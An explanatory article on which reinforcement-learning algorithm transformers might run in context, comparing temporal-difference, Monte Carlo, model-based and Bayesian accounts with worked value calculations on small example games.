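# Which reinforcement-learning algorithm does a transformer run in context? Telling apart temporal-difference, Monte Carlo, model-based and Bayesian accounts

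## In-context policy improvement and the question of which algorithm produces it

In-context reinforcement learning is a trained neural network's ability to choose better actions as its input fills with a record of earlier actions and their rewards. The network's weights stay fixed, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an algorithm adjusts them as the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, though work on it goes back at least to 2016.

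*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with a small game, written out as text for Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. The prompt gives the rules, which are to pick left or right and collect as many points as possible, followed by a log of past episodes. In one episode the player picks right, sees an orange, picks left and gets 6 points. In a later one the player picks left, sees an apple, picks right and gets 9 points. A new episode then begins, and the model has to make the next choice.

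Demircan and colleagues ran this game 100 times, with 30 episodes in each run, and chose the actions in the first seven episodes at random so that the log held some variety. Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than chance and often found the best pair of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. The larger model's weights stayed fixed throughout each run, and only its prompt changed. This is in-context policy improvement, in which a model makes better choices as its prompt accumulates experience.

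Two controls suggest that the better choices depend on the rewards and don't come only from copying patterns of action in the log. Demircan and colleagues had Llama predict another learner's moves on a 5×5 grid, and its predictions were worse when random numbers replaced the true rewards. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) withheld the reward from the input of a recurrent network, an older design that processes its input one step at a time, and its choices fell to chance.

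Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesize that the forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output, carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm, known or unknown. The main candidates are temporal-difference learning, which updates value estimates from one another; Monte Carlo, which averages the rewards that followed each state; model-based methods, which estimate how the game works and use that estimate to plan; and Bayesian methods, which weigh the possible games by their probability given the log. Moeini and colleagues also suggest that early systems may simply find the training task that most resembles the new one and act as if they were facing that task again.

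### States, returns and values

The standard description of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s,a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the fruit game, the states are the start, the apple and the orange. From the start, left leads to the apple and right leads to the orange, both for no points. The second choice earns the points and ends the episode. A bandit, the simplest case in this literature, is an MDP with one state and one choice per episode.

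A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an episode that pays nothing at the first step and 9 at the second has a return of 8.91 from the start. The value v_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Q_π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, so that

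Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v_π(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states.

Policy evaluation means estimating v_π for a fixed policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The new policy has new values, so we evaluate again, and repeating both steps can lead to the optimal policy. If we add two invented payoffs to the ones in the log, 1 point for left at the apple and 5 for right at the orange, the fruit game needs two rounds.

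| Policy under evaluation | Value of apple | Value of orange | Q(start, left) | Q(start, right) | Improved choice at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random everywhere | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.95 | 5.445 | Right |
| Right at start, best ending at each fruit | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.91 | 5.94 | Left |
| Left at start, best ending at each fruit | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.91 | 5.94 | Left (no change) |

Under the random policy, the apple looks worse than the orange because half the visits to the apple end with 1 point. The first improvement step corrects the final choices, but the player still wrongly picks the orange. The apple's estimated value rises to 9 only in a second evaluation, which uses the corrected final choices.

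In-context policy improvement means that the network's choices get better, which does not imply that the network internally alternates evaluation and improvement in this way. A network that recognised the game from its first few episodes could improve just as fast without estimating any values.

### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a language model, these are words and fragments of words. In models trained only on decision tasks, one token may hold a whole transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each of its vectors has 8,192 numbers.

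Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value (an unlucky word here, since it has nothing to do with expected return). The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the value vectors:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V,

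where D is the length of the vectors and softmax is the function that makes the weights. In the models at issue here a position can usually attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. The vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream, and at the last position the network converts its final state into probabilities for the next token or action.

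This design matters for the choice between algorithms. A recurrent network has to compress its past into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier position that fits in its context, so it can access episode 3 as directly as episode 29 when it chooses an action. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used this property in a three-layer transformer trained on navigation tasks. They placed the record of experience before the state that required a decision, so that past transitions could serve as stored memories. They found that the network also cached intermediate results in these memories and retrieved them at decision time, which means that part of the algorithm can run before the state requiring a decision appears in the input.

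Depth imposes a different kind of limit, because within one forward pass a signal can go through only as many successive steps as there are layers. But each layer adds a correction to a running total, as does one step of an iterative learning algorithm. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on that resemblance, using linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax. It studies only policy evaluation, in which the network estimates values but does not choose actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the approach to SARSA and actor-critic, two classical methods that improve a policy as they evaluate it.

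### Four training routes

How surprising it would be to find a particular algorithm inside a network depends on what the network's training rewarded. Most of the research uses one of four training approaches.

- Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict each next action in the saved learning histories of conventional algorithms, over stretches long enough to span several episodes and so to include the learner's progress. The target contains an algorithm, since an algorithm produced every action in it.
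- Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict the optimal action in a given state from a data set of interactions with the task, which even a random policy may have collected. The target contains the right answer but no method for reaching it, although in theory an ideal DPT acts as a Bayesian sampler.
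- Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues in the same year, used a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm to set a recurrent network's weights across many tasks, while the network's activations carried the fast learning within each task. The target is reward alone, and it contains no algorithm for the network to copy.
- Developers of language models such as Llama train them to predict the next token of ordinary text. That target contains no reinforcement-learning algorithm by design, though text on such a scale surely includes accounts of people learning by trial and error.

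*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups DPT with imitation of learning histories, as methods whose training targets already contain the update rule. That description fits learning histories better than DPT, which is trained on optimal-action labels. Such a label comes from someone who knows the task, and it does not show how a learner with three ambiguous observations should behave. Lee and colleagues found that DPT explores in bandit problems about as well as hand-designed algorithms, even though no label in its training demonstrated exploration.

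Even a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm may not copy it faithfully. The transformer of Laskin and colleagues learned new tasks from less data than the algorithm whose histories it had imitated. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in RL², a network trained to maximise reward over several episodes of one task gains by exploring early, because it can use what it finds in the remaining episodes. Training on reward alone therefore favours exploration, but it does not determine how the network explores.

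The algorithm that trains the weights also doesn't determine the one that runs in context. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), which falls outside the four routes, is an example. Its training target is the reward just received plus the network's own highest Q-value estimate for the next step. This is bootstrapping, the update of one estimate from another, but it happens while the weights are changing. Once the weights are fixed, the network could compute accurate Q-values from its context by bootstrapping or by some other method.

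Evidence that language models improve in context has grown faster than evidence about the mechanism. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models of 500 million to 70 billion parameters classification tasks with rewards instead of correct answers. The models learned, although learning was unstable until the researchers addressed the problem, and the models showed basic limits in reasoning about their errors. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) kept all of a model's earlier responses in the prompt with a numerical score for each. New responses improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own responses. Any of the candidate algorithms could produce this improvement.

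### Three claims about an algorithm

The statement that a model "does temporal-difference learning" can mean three things, which need different evidence.

A model matches algorithm X behaviourally if, given the same experience, it makes the choices X predicts. The usual test fits X and some rival algorithms to a record of the model's choices and compares how probable each makes those choices, so it can only favour X over the rivals included. In the fruit game, Demircan and colleagues compared Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, with a learner that used only immediate reward and with a habit of repeating past actions. Q-learning fitted best, which is good evidence that Llama's choices take later rewards into account. But Monte Carlo and model-based learners also do this, and the comparison included neither.

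In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a model-free method, one that learns values or a policy without a model of the environment. On a two-step task from neuroscience, the network's choices showed the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of model-based planning, but they cautioned that the pattern could have other interpretations.

A representational match means that activity inside the network tracks the quantities that X computes. The telling quantities are the ones that rival algorithms do not need. Accurate values are weak evidence, since several of the candidates arrive at them. The temporal-difference error is more specific:

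δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

the gap between the current estimate for a choice and the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. Demircan and colleagues found a feature in Llama's residual stream whose activity correlated with this error at 0.58. By itself a correlation leaves two doubts: the feature may follow something merely related to the error, such as surprise, and the rest of the network may make no use of it.

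A causal match means that the model's choices depend on those variables in the way X requires. When Demircan and colleagues set the feature to zero, Llama scored worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning, while removing a feature unrelated to the error did not make them look less like Q-learning. This shows that the choices depend on the feature, but not that they depend on it in the way Q-learning requires. In Q-learning, the error δ changes an estimate by a fixed rule, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. Artificially increasing the error after "right at the apple" should therefore make that choice more likely on the next visit to the apple, by an amount the rule predicts, and should not change the estimates for the orange. A drop in performance after the feature is damaged is much weaker evidence, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the fit between Llama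 and Q-learning is imperfect.

The Bayesian account is often a claim about behaviour alone. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) define a posterior sampler by its action probabilities and do not require the network to hold an explicit posterior. The DPT models they tested came close to a Bayesian sampler in overall performance, but finer measurements showed that the models' action probabilities shifted after changes to the context that should not affect a Bayesian sampler.

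A network's behaviour can suggest the wrong algorithm, as Fang and Rajan's navigation model shows. After seeing only a roundabout path to a reward, the model took a shortcut in over 60 per cent of test runs, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy, and often passed through places that were absent from its context. Fang and Rajan found neither standard model-based planning nor a standard model-free method in its computation, although most observers would call this behaviour planning with a map. A given network may therefore use an algorithm that nobody had proposed as a candidate.

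## Four accounts compared on one small data set

The four accounts make different predictions even on a data set of eight short episodes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The episodes involve two states, A and B.

- One episode starts in A, pays 0, moves to B, pays 0 again and ends.
- Six episodes start in B, pay 1 and end.
- One episode starts in B, pays 0 and ends.

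The player has no actions to choose, so the task is only policy evaluation. The player does not discount later rewards (γ = 1), and V(A) and V(B) are the player's estimates of the two values.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates

A Monte Carlo player averages the returns that followed each state:

V(s) = (sum of the returns after visits to s) / (number of visits to s).

The returns after the eight visits to B add up to 6, so V(B) = 6/8 = 0.75. The only visit to A had a return of 0, so V(A) = 0.

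The player can also adjust the estimates little by little instead of keeping every return. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, sets out a Monte Carlo rule of this kind and the simplest temporal-difference (TD) rule:

Monte Carlo: V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

TD: V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Both rules move the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target. The Monte Carlo target is the full return G, which the player learns only when the episode ends. The TD rule bootstraps, meaning that its target is the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state, so the player can update after a single step.

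The TD rule gives different estimates depending on how often the player applies it. Suppose both estimates start at 0, α is 0.1, and the player goes through the episodes once in the order above. On the move from A to B, the target is 0 + V(B), which is still 0, so V(A) does not change. The player never returns to A, so V(A) ends at 0, while V(B) ends at 0.42. One-pass TD gives the same value for A as Monte Carlo only because the player visited A before learning anything about B. If the A episode came last, V(A) would end at 0.04.

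In batch TD, the player stores all the transitions, adds up the changes that they call for, applies the total and repeats. The first sweep raises V(B) to 0.6 and leaves V(A) at 0. The second raises them to 0.72 and 0.06. The value of B reaches A slowly, and V(A) passes 0.5 only on the twelfth sweep. The estimates stop moving when the changes for each state add up to zero:

for B: 6 − 8V(B) = 0, so V(B) = 0.75

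for A: 0 + V(B) − V(A) = 0, so V(A) = 0.75

The number of sweeps matters for transformers, because Wang and colleagues constructed one in which each layer performs one step of batch TD.

Which estimate for A is better, 0 or 0.75, depends on whether the game is Markov. The Monte Carlo estimates minimize squared error on the observed returns, and for A that error is zero. But if the game is Markov, the average reward from B is the same however the player got there, so the seven episodes that began in B are also evidence about A, and 0.75 should predict future episodes better. If the average reward from B is lower for players who arrive from A, 0 may be closer to the truth. One visit to A is too little data to tell which is the case.

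A method called TD(λ) covers the range between the two answers. It averages targets that look different numbers of steps ahead, and the parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the longer ones get. From A there are only two targets, the one-step target and the full return, so

G^λ = (1 − λ)[r + γV(B)] + λG = (1 − λ) × 0.75 + λ × 0.

Repeating TD(λ) until its values converge gives V(A) = 0.75(1 − λ), which equals the batch TD answer when λ = 0 and the Monte Carlo answer when λ = 1. V(B) is 0.75 for every λ, because every episode ends one step after B and the TD and Monte Carlo targets for B are therefore the same.

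The difference comes from how each method uses the prediction errors. Suppose V(A) and V(B) are both 0.75 and the learner replays the first episode. The TD error is 0 on the step from A to B and −0.75 on the last step, where the reward is 0. The Monte Carlo error at A is the sum of the two, −0.75. Ordinary TD uses the last error to lower only V(B). Monte Carlo also uses it to lower V(A), and TD(λ) passes a fraction λ of it back to A.

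### Estimating the game first

A model-based player first estimates how the game works. The simplest estimates are the observed frequencies and averages:

p̂(s′|s) = (number of moves from s to s′) / (number of visits to s)

r̂(s) = average reward received on leaving s

The player then finds the values that would be correct if these estimates were the truth:

V(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s)V(s′).

This is certainty equivalence. A led to B on its one visit, so the estimated probability of that move is 1. The reward was 0 at A and averaged 0.75 at B, which gives V(B) = 0.75 and V(A) = 0 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Batch TD converges to the same values, because it always converges to the certainty-equivalence answer when each state has its own estimate.

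Certainty equivalence treats a single move from A to B as proof that A always leads to B. A Bayesian player instead keeps a probability for every version of the game that could have produced the data. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses Bayes' rule in this way for unknown transitions:

P(game | data) ∝ P(data | game) × P(game).

P(game) is the prior, the player's belief before any episodes, and P(game | data) is the posterior. Suppose the player knows that A itself pays 0, that A leads either to B or to the end, and that B pays either 1 or 0. Two probabilities are then unknown, the chance that A leads to B and the chance that B pays. With a uniform prior on each, every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, and the posterior average has a simple form:

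average = (times it happened + 1) / (opportunities + 2).

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary observations, one of each outcome. The player's average estimate for B is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7, and the average chance that A leads to B is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. The two unknowns are independent under the prior, so V(A) is the product of their averages, 0.67 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47.

Most of the gap between 0.47 and 0.75 comes from uncertainty about where A leads. V(A) is 0.7 if the prior assigns probability 1 to A leading to B, but it can be much lower if the prior allows many destinations. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) warns that in a large state space, a player with a standard prior may need many examples to learn that most next states are very unlikely. With ten equally plausible destinations, for instance, observing one move from A to B raises the average probability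 of that move only from 1/10 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

### Entering A or taking a sure 0.5

Before the next episode, the player can either enter A or take a sure payment of 0.5. The player uses these estimates for policy improvement by picking the option with the higher estimated value.

| Player's method | V(B) | V(A) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.75 | 0 | Takes 0.5 |
| Batch TD, run until it settles | 0.75 | 0.75 | Enters A |
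| Certainty equivalence | 0.75 | 0.75 | Enters A |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Enters A |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Takes 0.5 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.70 | 0.47 | Takes 0.5 |
| Bayesian, certain that A leads to B | 0.70 | 0.70 | Enters A |

The Monte Carlo player and the Bayesian with uniform priors both choose not to enter A, but for different reasons. The Monte Carlo player stays out because A has paid nothing so far. The Bayesian expects B to pay well but is not sure that A leads there. If the sure payment were 0.4, the Bayesian would enter A and the Monte Carlo player still would not. An experimenter could find any player's V(A) by varying the sure payment, but no payment would distinguish batch TD from certainty equivalence on these data.

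The choice also depends on how long the player computes. The batch TD player of the earlier calculation would take the 0.5 after eleven sweeps and enter A after twelve. For TD(λ), the switch comes at λ = 1/3. We therefore can't predict a player's choice from the fact that it "uses TD" unless we also know the number of sweeps and the value of λ.

The two Bayesians have seen the same eight episodes and apply the same rule, yet they make opposite choices because their priors differ. An observer therefore needs to know a Bayesian's prior to predict its choice. In the bandit setting, Chen and colleagues suggest finding a trained network's prior by giving it an empty context, so that it has no information about the current task, and interpreting its action probabilities as the prior.

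Bayesian players with the same posterior can still choose differently. The players in the table compare average values. A player who uses posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling in bandits, draws one version of the game from the posterior and makes the best choice for that version. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, explains that such a player chooses each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that A is worth more than 0.5 is about 45 per cent, so the player enters A in about that share of runs, although its average value for A is below 0.5. If the prior gives probability 1 to A leading to B, the figure rises to 91 per cent.

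The survey also covers Bayes-UCB, in which the player ranks actions optimistically, by a high percentile of the posterior instead of the average. With uniform priors, the 90th percentile for A is above 0.7, so a player using that percentile would enter A.

A Bayesian can also plan for what future choices will reveal. Suppose the player will get the same offer three times and the game does not change. Taking 0.5 each time pays 1.5. Entering A in the first round has an expected payment of only 0.47, but if A leads to B and B pays 1, V(A) rises to 0.55 and A becomes the better choice in the second round. After any other result, the player can take 0.5 in both remaining rounds. The expected total for entering A first is therefore 1.517, so the planner enters. With only two rounds, the expected total for entering first is 0.988, while taking 0.5 twice pays 1, so the planner takes the sure payment.

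*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this kind of planning as an ordinary MDP in which the state includes the player's belief b:

V*(s,b) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b,a)V*(s′,b′)].

P(s′|s,b,a) averages the transition probabilities over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the player has seen the next state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. An exact solution is infeasible for most games because the number of possible beliefs grows with every observation, so researchers use approximations. A network is therefore unlikely to do exact Bayesian planning in a large task, though it could still approximate the choices that such planning would produce.

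### Three questions behind the labels

The usual names for the four accounts describe three different aspects of learning. "Temporal-difference" and "Monte Carlo" describe the target towards which the player moves an estimate. "Model-based" means that the player stores an estimate of the game instead of a list of values. "Bayesian" means that the player represents uncertainty with a posterior instead of using a single best estimate (a point estimate). A full description of a learner covers all three aspects, and many combinations exist.

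| Method | Target of learning | What the player stores | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Full return | Values | Point estimate |
| TD | Reward plus next value | Values | Point estimate |
| Certainty equivalence | Next state and reward | Model | Point estimate |
| Successor representation learned by TD | Current visit plus predicted later visits | Expected visits, and rewards | Point estimate |
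| Bayesian TD | Reward plus next value | Values | Posterior |
| Posterior sampling or Bayesian planning over games | Next state and reward | Model | Posterior |

Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, drew a similar distinction between theories of how animals learn to expect rewards. He separated whether the animal learns about immediate or long-run reward from whether it learns a point estimate or a posterior. TD learning gives a point estimate of long-run reward, while the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, gives a posterior over immediate reward. Gershman combined the two in Kalman TD, which gives a posterior over long-run reward and explains experimental results that neither method explains alone.

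**Bayesian TD.** Methods of this kind treat each observed reward as noisy evidence about the difference between two values. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes a version called Gaussian process TD, which assumes that

r = Q(z) − γQ(z′) + noise,

where z and z′ are successive pairs of state and action. It places a prior on Q and computes the posterior with Bayes' rule. In the A–B game, which has no actions, the observed move from A to B becomes evidence that V(A) and V(B) are close, and each payment from B becomes evidence about V(B).

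If both values have a normal prior centred on 0, with ten times the variance of the noise, the posterior means are 0.73 for B and 0.67 for A. These are close to the batch TD estimates, and they move towards 0.75 as the prior gets broader. But the posterior variance for A is about eight times that for B, since the player has visited A only once. The posterior also links the two states, so if one more episode starts in B and gives a reward of 0, the estimate for B falls to 0.65 and the estimate for A falls to 0.59. The ordinary TD rule would change only V(B) after that episode. A player who stores only values and their uncertainty can therefore revise a state's value without revisiting the state, which might look like the work of a model.

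Kalman TD also updates by multiplying a TD error by a learning rate, but the rate depends on the player's uncertainty. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) derives the classical TD update as a special case of a Bayesian estimate. So a TD error inside a network would not rule out a Bayesian account. The experimenter would also need to know whether the network adjusts its learning rate as its uncertainty changes.

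Bayesian TD has a posterior over values, while the Bayesian player with uniform priors has a posterior over games, from which values follow. With the priors used here, Bayesian TD values A at 0.67 and the Bayesian player values it at 0.47, so they make opposite choices when offered 0.5. Bayesian TD can also fail where a posterior over games does not. Geist and Pietquin (2014) acknowledge in *Kalman Temporal Differences* that the first version of their method gives biased estimates when transitions are random, and they needed an extended version to handle such games.

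**The successor representation.** This method stores something between values and a model. For each state, the player keeps a table M of expected discounted future visits to every state, together with an estimate R of the average reward in each. The values follow by multiplication:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′).

An episode that starts in A contains one visit to A and one to B, so M(A,A) = 1 and M(A,B) = 1. With R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 0.75, V(A) is 0.75. The player can learn M by bootstrapping, with an error that Demircan and colleagues write as

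δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′,:) − M(s,:).

Here 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 for every other state, and M(s,:) is the table's row for state s. The rule is the TD rule with visits in place of rewards. But a player who counted visits over complete episodes, as Monte Carlo does, would get the same table and also arrive at 0.75. The Monte Carlo player in the first calculation gets 0 because it averages only the rewards that followed A, ignoring the rewards from B in the other episodes. The estimate therefore depends less here on whether the player uses TD or Monte Carlo than on whether it learns about visits or rewards.

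The table lets the player adjust easily to new rewards, but not to new transitions. If the player learns that B now pays 0.2 on average, V(A) becomes 0.2 as soon as the player multiplies again. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* makes the general point that values adapt to new rewards about as fast as in a model-based method, although the player can learn the table without a model. To see the problem with transitions, suppose we add a state C that always leads to A. The player then starts in A and finds that A now ends the game without reaching B. A model-based player can immediately work out that C has lost its value. But the row of M for C still contains one future visit to B, so V(C) stays too high until the player corrects that row.

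*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) examined this weakness in simulated mazes and proposed two remedies. The player can recompute the table when a choice comes up, or update it between choices by replaying past experience. The paper also discusses Dyna, an older design that applies the TD rule to transitions drawn from a learned model or replayed from memory. With enough replay, its values come close to those of a model-based method. Dyna has a TD target but can also store a model, so neither "TD" nor "model-based" alone fully describes it.

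Storage is particularly hard to use as evidence of which method a transformer runs, because the context already holds the transitions. The network could replay them, count them, or tabulate visits, so their presence is compatible with every method in the table.

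## Why different algorithms produce nearly the same behaviour

Batch TD and certainty equivalence both valued A at 0.75 in the eight textbook episodes, and they agree on any other set of episodes too. Several such equalities connect the four accounts. Each holds only under certain conditions, so an experimenter who wants to tell two algorithms apart has to find a task that violates those conditions.

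### Batch TD and planning in an estimated model

Batch TD stops changing V(s) when the errors from all recorded visits to s add up to zero:

Σ [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = 0.

Let N(s) be the number of visits to s and N(s,s′) the number of moves from s to s′. If we group the terms by next state and divide by N(s), we get

V(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ [N(s,s′)/N(s)] V(s′).

The fraction N(s,s′)/N(s) is the estimated transition probability, so this equation defines the certainty-equivalent values. It has a single solution if γ is below 1 or if every recorded episode ends. Batch TD converges to that solution when its learning rate is small enough.

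The proof assumes that each state has its own estimate and that the model-based player uses average rewards. *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP*, a blog post that works through the proof, explains why the averages matter. A player who picks the model that makes the record most probable will use the average if they assume normally distributed rewards, but the median if they assume a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The median reward from B is 1, so a player using the median would value A at 1 instead of 0.75.

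The two methods can also agree before the values settle. If batch TD divides each state's total change by N(s) and uses a learning rate of 1, each sweep replaces V(s) with the average of r + γV(s′), which is exactly one step of policy evaluation in the estimated model. Starting from zero, both methods give V(B) = 0.75 and V(A) = 0 after one sweep, and 0.75 for both states after two. The blog post compares them on 6,000 recorded transitions from a 256×256 grid. The updates were mathematically identical, and only running time and memory differed, because one method used a list of transitions and the other a table of counts. So even if a transformer has too few layers to finish the calculation, we may not be able to tell from its value estimates which method it uses.

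Experience replay, in which a learner stores transitions and learns from them again later, can also match model-based learning. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, point out that a model produces the same updates as replay if it perfectly fits the stored transitions and generates experience only from recorded states. Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, proved that a model-based evaluation method and a model-free method with replay produce exactly the same sequence of value estimates. In their view, we can regard the stored experience as the model or as a way to do without one.

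Large networks rarely keep a separate estimate for each state. A common simplification is to write the value as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved that the equality still holds in this case. A single feature is enough to see why. Let x be the feature of the current state and x′ that of the next state, with x′ = 0 at the end of an episode, and let V = wx. Linear TD settles when the errors, each multiplied by x, add up to zero:

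w = Σxr / (Σx² − γΣxx′).

A model-based player instead predicts the next feature as px and the reward as cx. The least-squares fits are p = Σxx′/Σx² and c = Σxr/Σx². In this model, the rewards from a state with feature x add up to cx + γpcx + γ²p²cx + …, so that

w = c / (1 − γp),

which is the same number. If we set x = 2 for A and x = 1 for B in the eight episodes, both methods find w = 0.6 and value A at 1.2, although no episode can pay more than 1. Two methods that share the same features can therefore make the same mistake.

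The equality holds only if the absolute value of γp is less than 1, since otherwise the model predicts unlimited reward. Parr and colleagues give the corresponding condition for many features and show that the result applies to each evaluation step when a learner alternates between evaluation and policy improvement. This result is directly relevant to the linear-attention transformers of Wang and colleagues, which also estimate values from features.

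Van Hasselt and colleagues warn that these equalities do not easily extend to nonlinear functions or to learning which actions to take. A model can also predict what would happen in states the learner has never visited, which a replay memory cannot do. In one of their experiments, learners had to find their way through a grid of four rooms. When 20 per cent of moves went to a random neighbouring cell, the learner trained on transitions from a forward model did not converge to the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the model sampled the next state and the reward independently, which could produce inconsistent transitions. If so, the failure came from how they built the model and is not a general feature of planning.

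Fast learning does not reliably indicate a model either. Parr and colleagues describe efficient use of data as the classical advantage of learning a model, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that a replay-based learner outscored a model-based one in Atari games while using less experience and computation.

### Monte Carlo as a sum of TD errors

Consider an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The TD errors at the first two steps are

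δ₀ = R₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

δ₁ = R₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁).

In the sum δ₀ + γδ₁, the two terms that contain V(s₁) cancel. If we continue to the end of the episode, every intermediate value cancels in the same way:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − V(s₀).

The right-hand side is the Monte Carlo error. TD(1), which is TD(λ) with λ = 1, passes each TD error back to all the earlier states in the episode with only the discount applied, so the total change to each state's estimated value equals the Monte Carlo change. Sutton proved this for undiscounted linear predictions in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). With TD(1), the learner can add up the changes during the episode instead of storing every prediction until the end.

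*Temporal-Difference Learning* notes that the identity is exact only if the estimates stay fixed during the episode. Suppose a player starts in state X with V(X) = 0, receives 1, returns to X, and then receives 0 as the episode ends. With α = 0.5, a player who updates only at the end adds half of each error, which gives V(X) = 0.5(1 + 0) = 0.5. A TD(1) player who updates at every step raises V(X) to 0.5 after the first reward. The second error is then −0.5, and it applies to both visits to X, so V(X) falls back to 0. When each state has its own estimate, this discrepancy appears only if an episode revisits a state, and it is small when α is small.

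A learner can compute a TD error at every step and still end up with Monte Carlo estimates. To tell the two methods apart, an experimenter who finds a TD error inside a network also needs to know how far back the network passes it.

### Bandits and the running average

A bandit has no next state to value, so the TD target is just r, and the full return is also r. Both rules become

V ← V + α(r − V).

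Sutton pointed out in 1988 that TD cannot be distinguished from learning directly from outcomes when each outcome arrives in a single step. If the step size α is 1/n at the nth reward, the update rule computes a running average of the rewards, which is also the certainty-equivalence estimate.

The average belief of a Bayesian player follows nearly the same rule. Suppose an option pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. A Beta(a,b) prior has the same effect as a imaginary payments and b imaginary failures. After n pulls with k payments, the posterior mean is m = (a + k)/(a + b + n). The next reward r changes it to (a + k + r)/(a + b + n + 1), which we can rearrange as

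m ← m + (r − m)/(a + b + n + 1).

This is the rule above with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the first three rates are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The table shows how three learners respond to the rewards 1, 0 and 1.

| Reward | Running average | Beta posterior mean | Fixed rate of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
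| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After three rewards, the estimates of the Bayesian and the fixed-rate learner differ by less than 0.002. Changing the order of the rewards can distinguish them. The fixed-rate learner ends at 0.65 after rewards of 0, 1, 1 and at 0.54 after 1, 1, 0. The Bayesian ends at 0.60 in both cases. But this test measures only how the learning rate changes. TD and Monte Carlo learners with the same rate would make identical estimates, and a Bayesian who believed that the option's payoff drifts over time would also give more weight to recent rewards.

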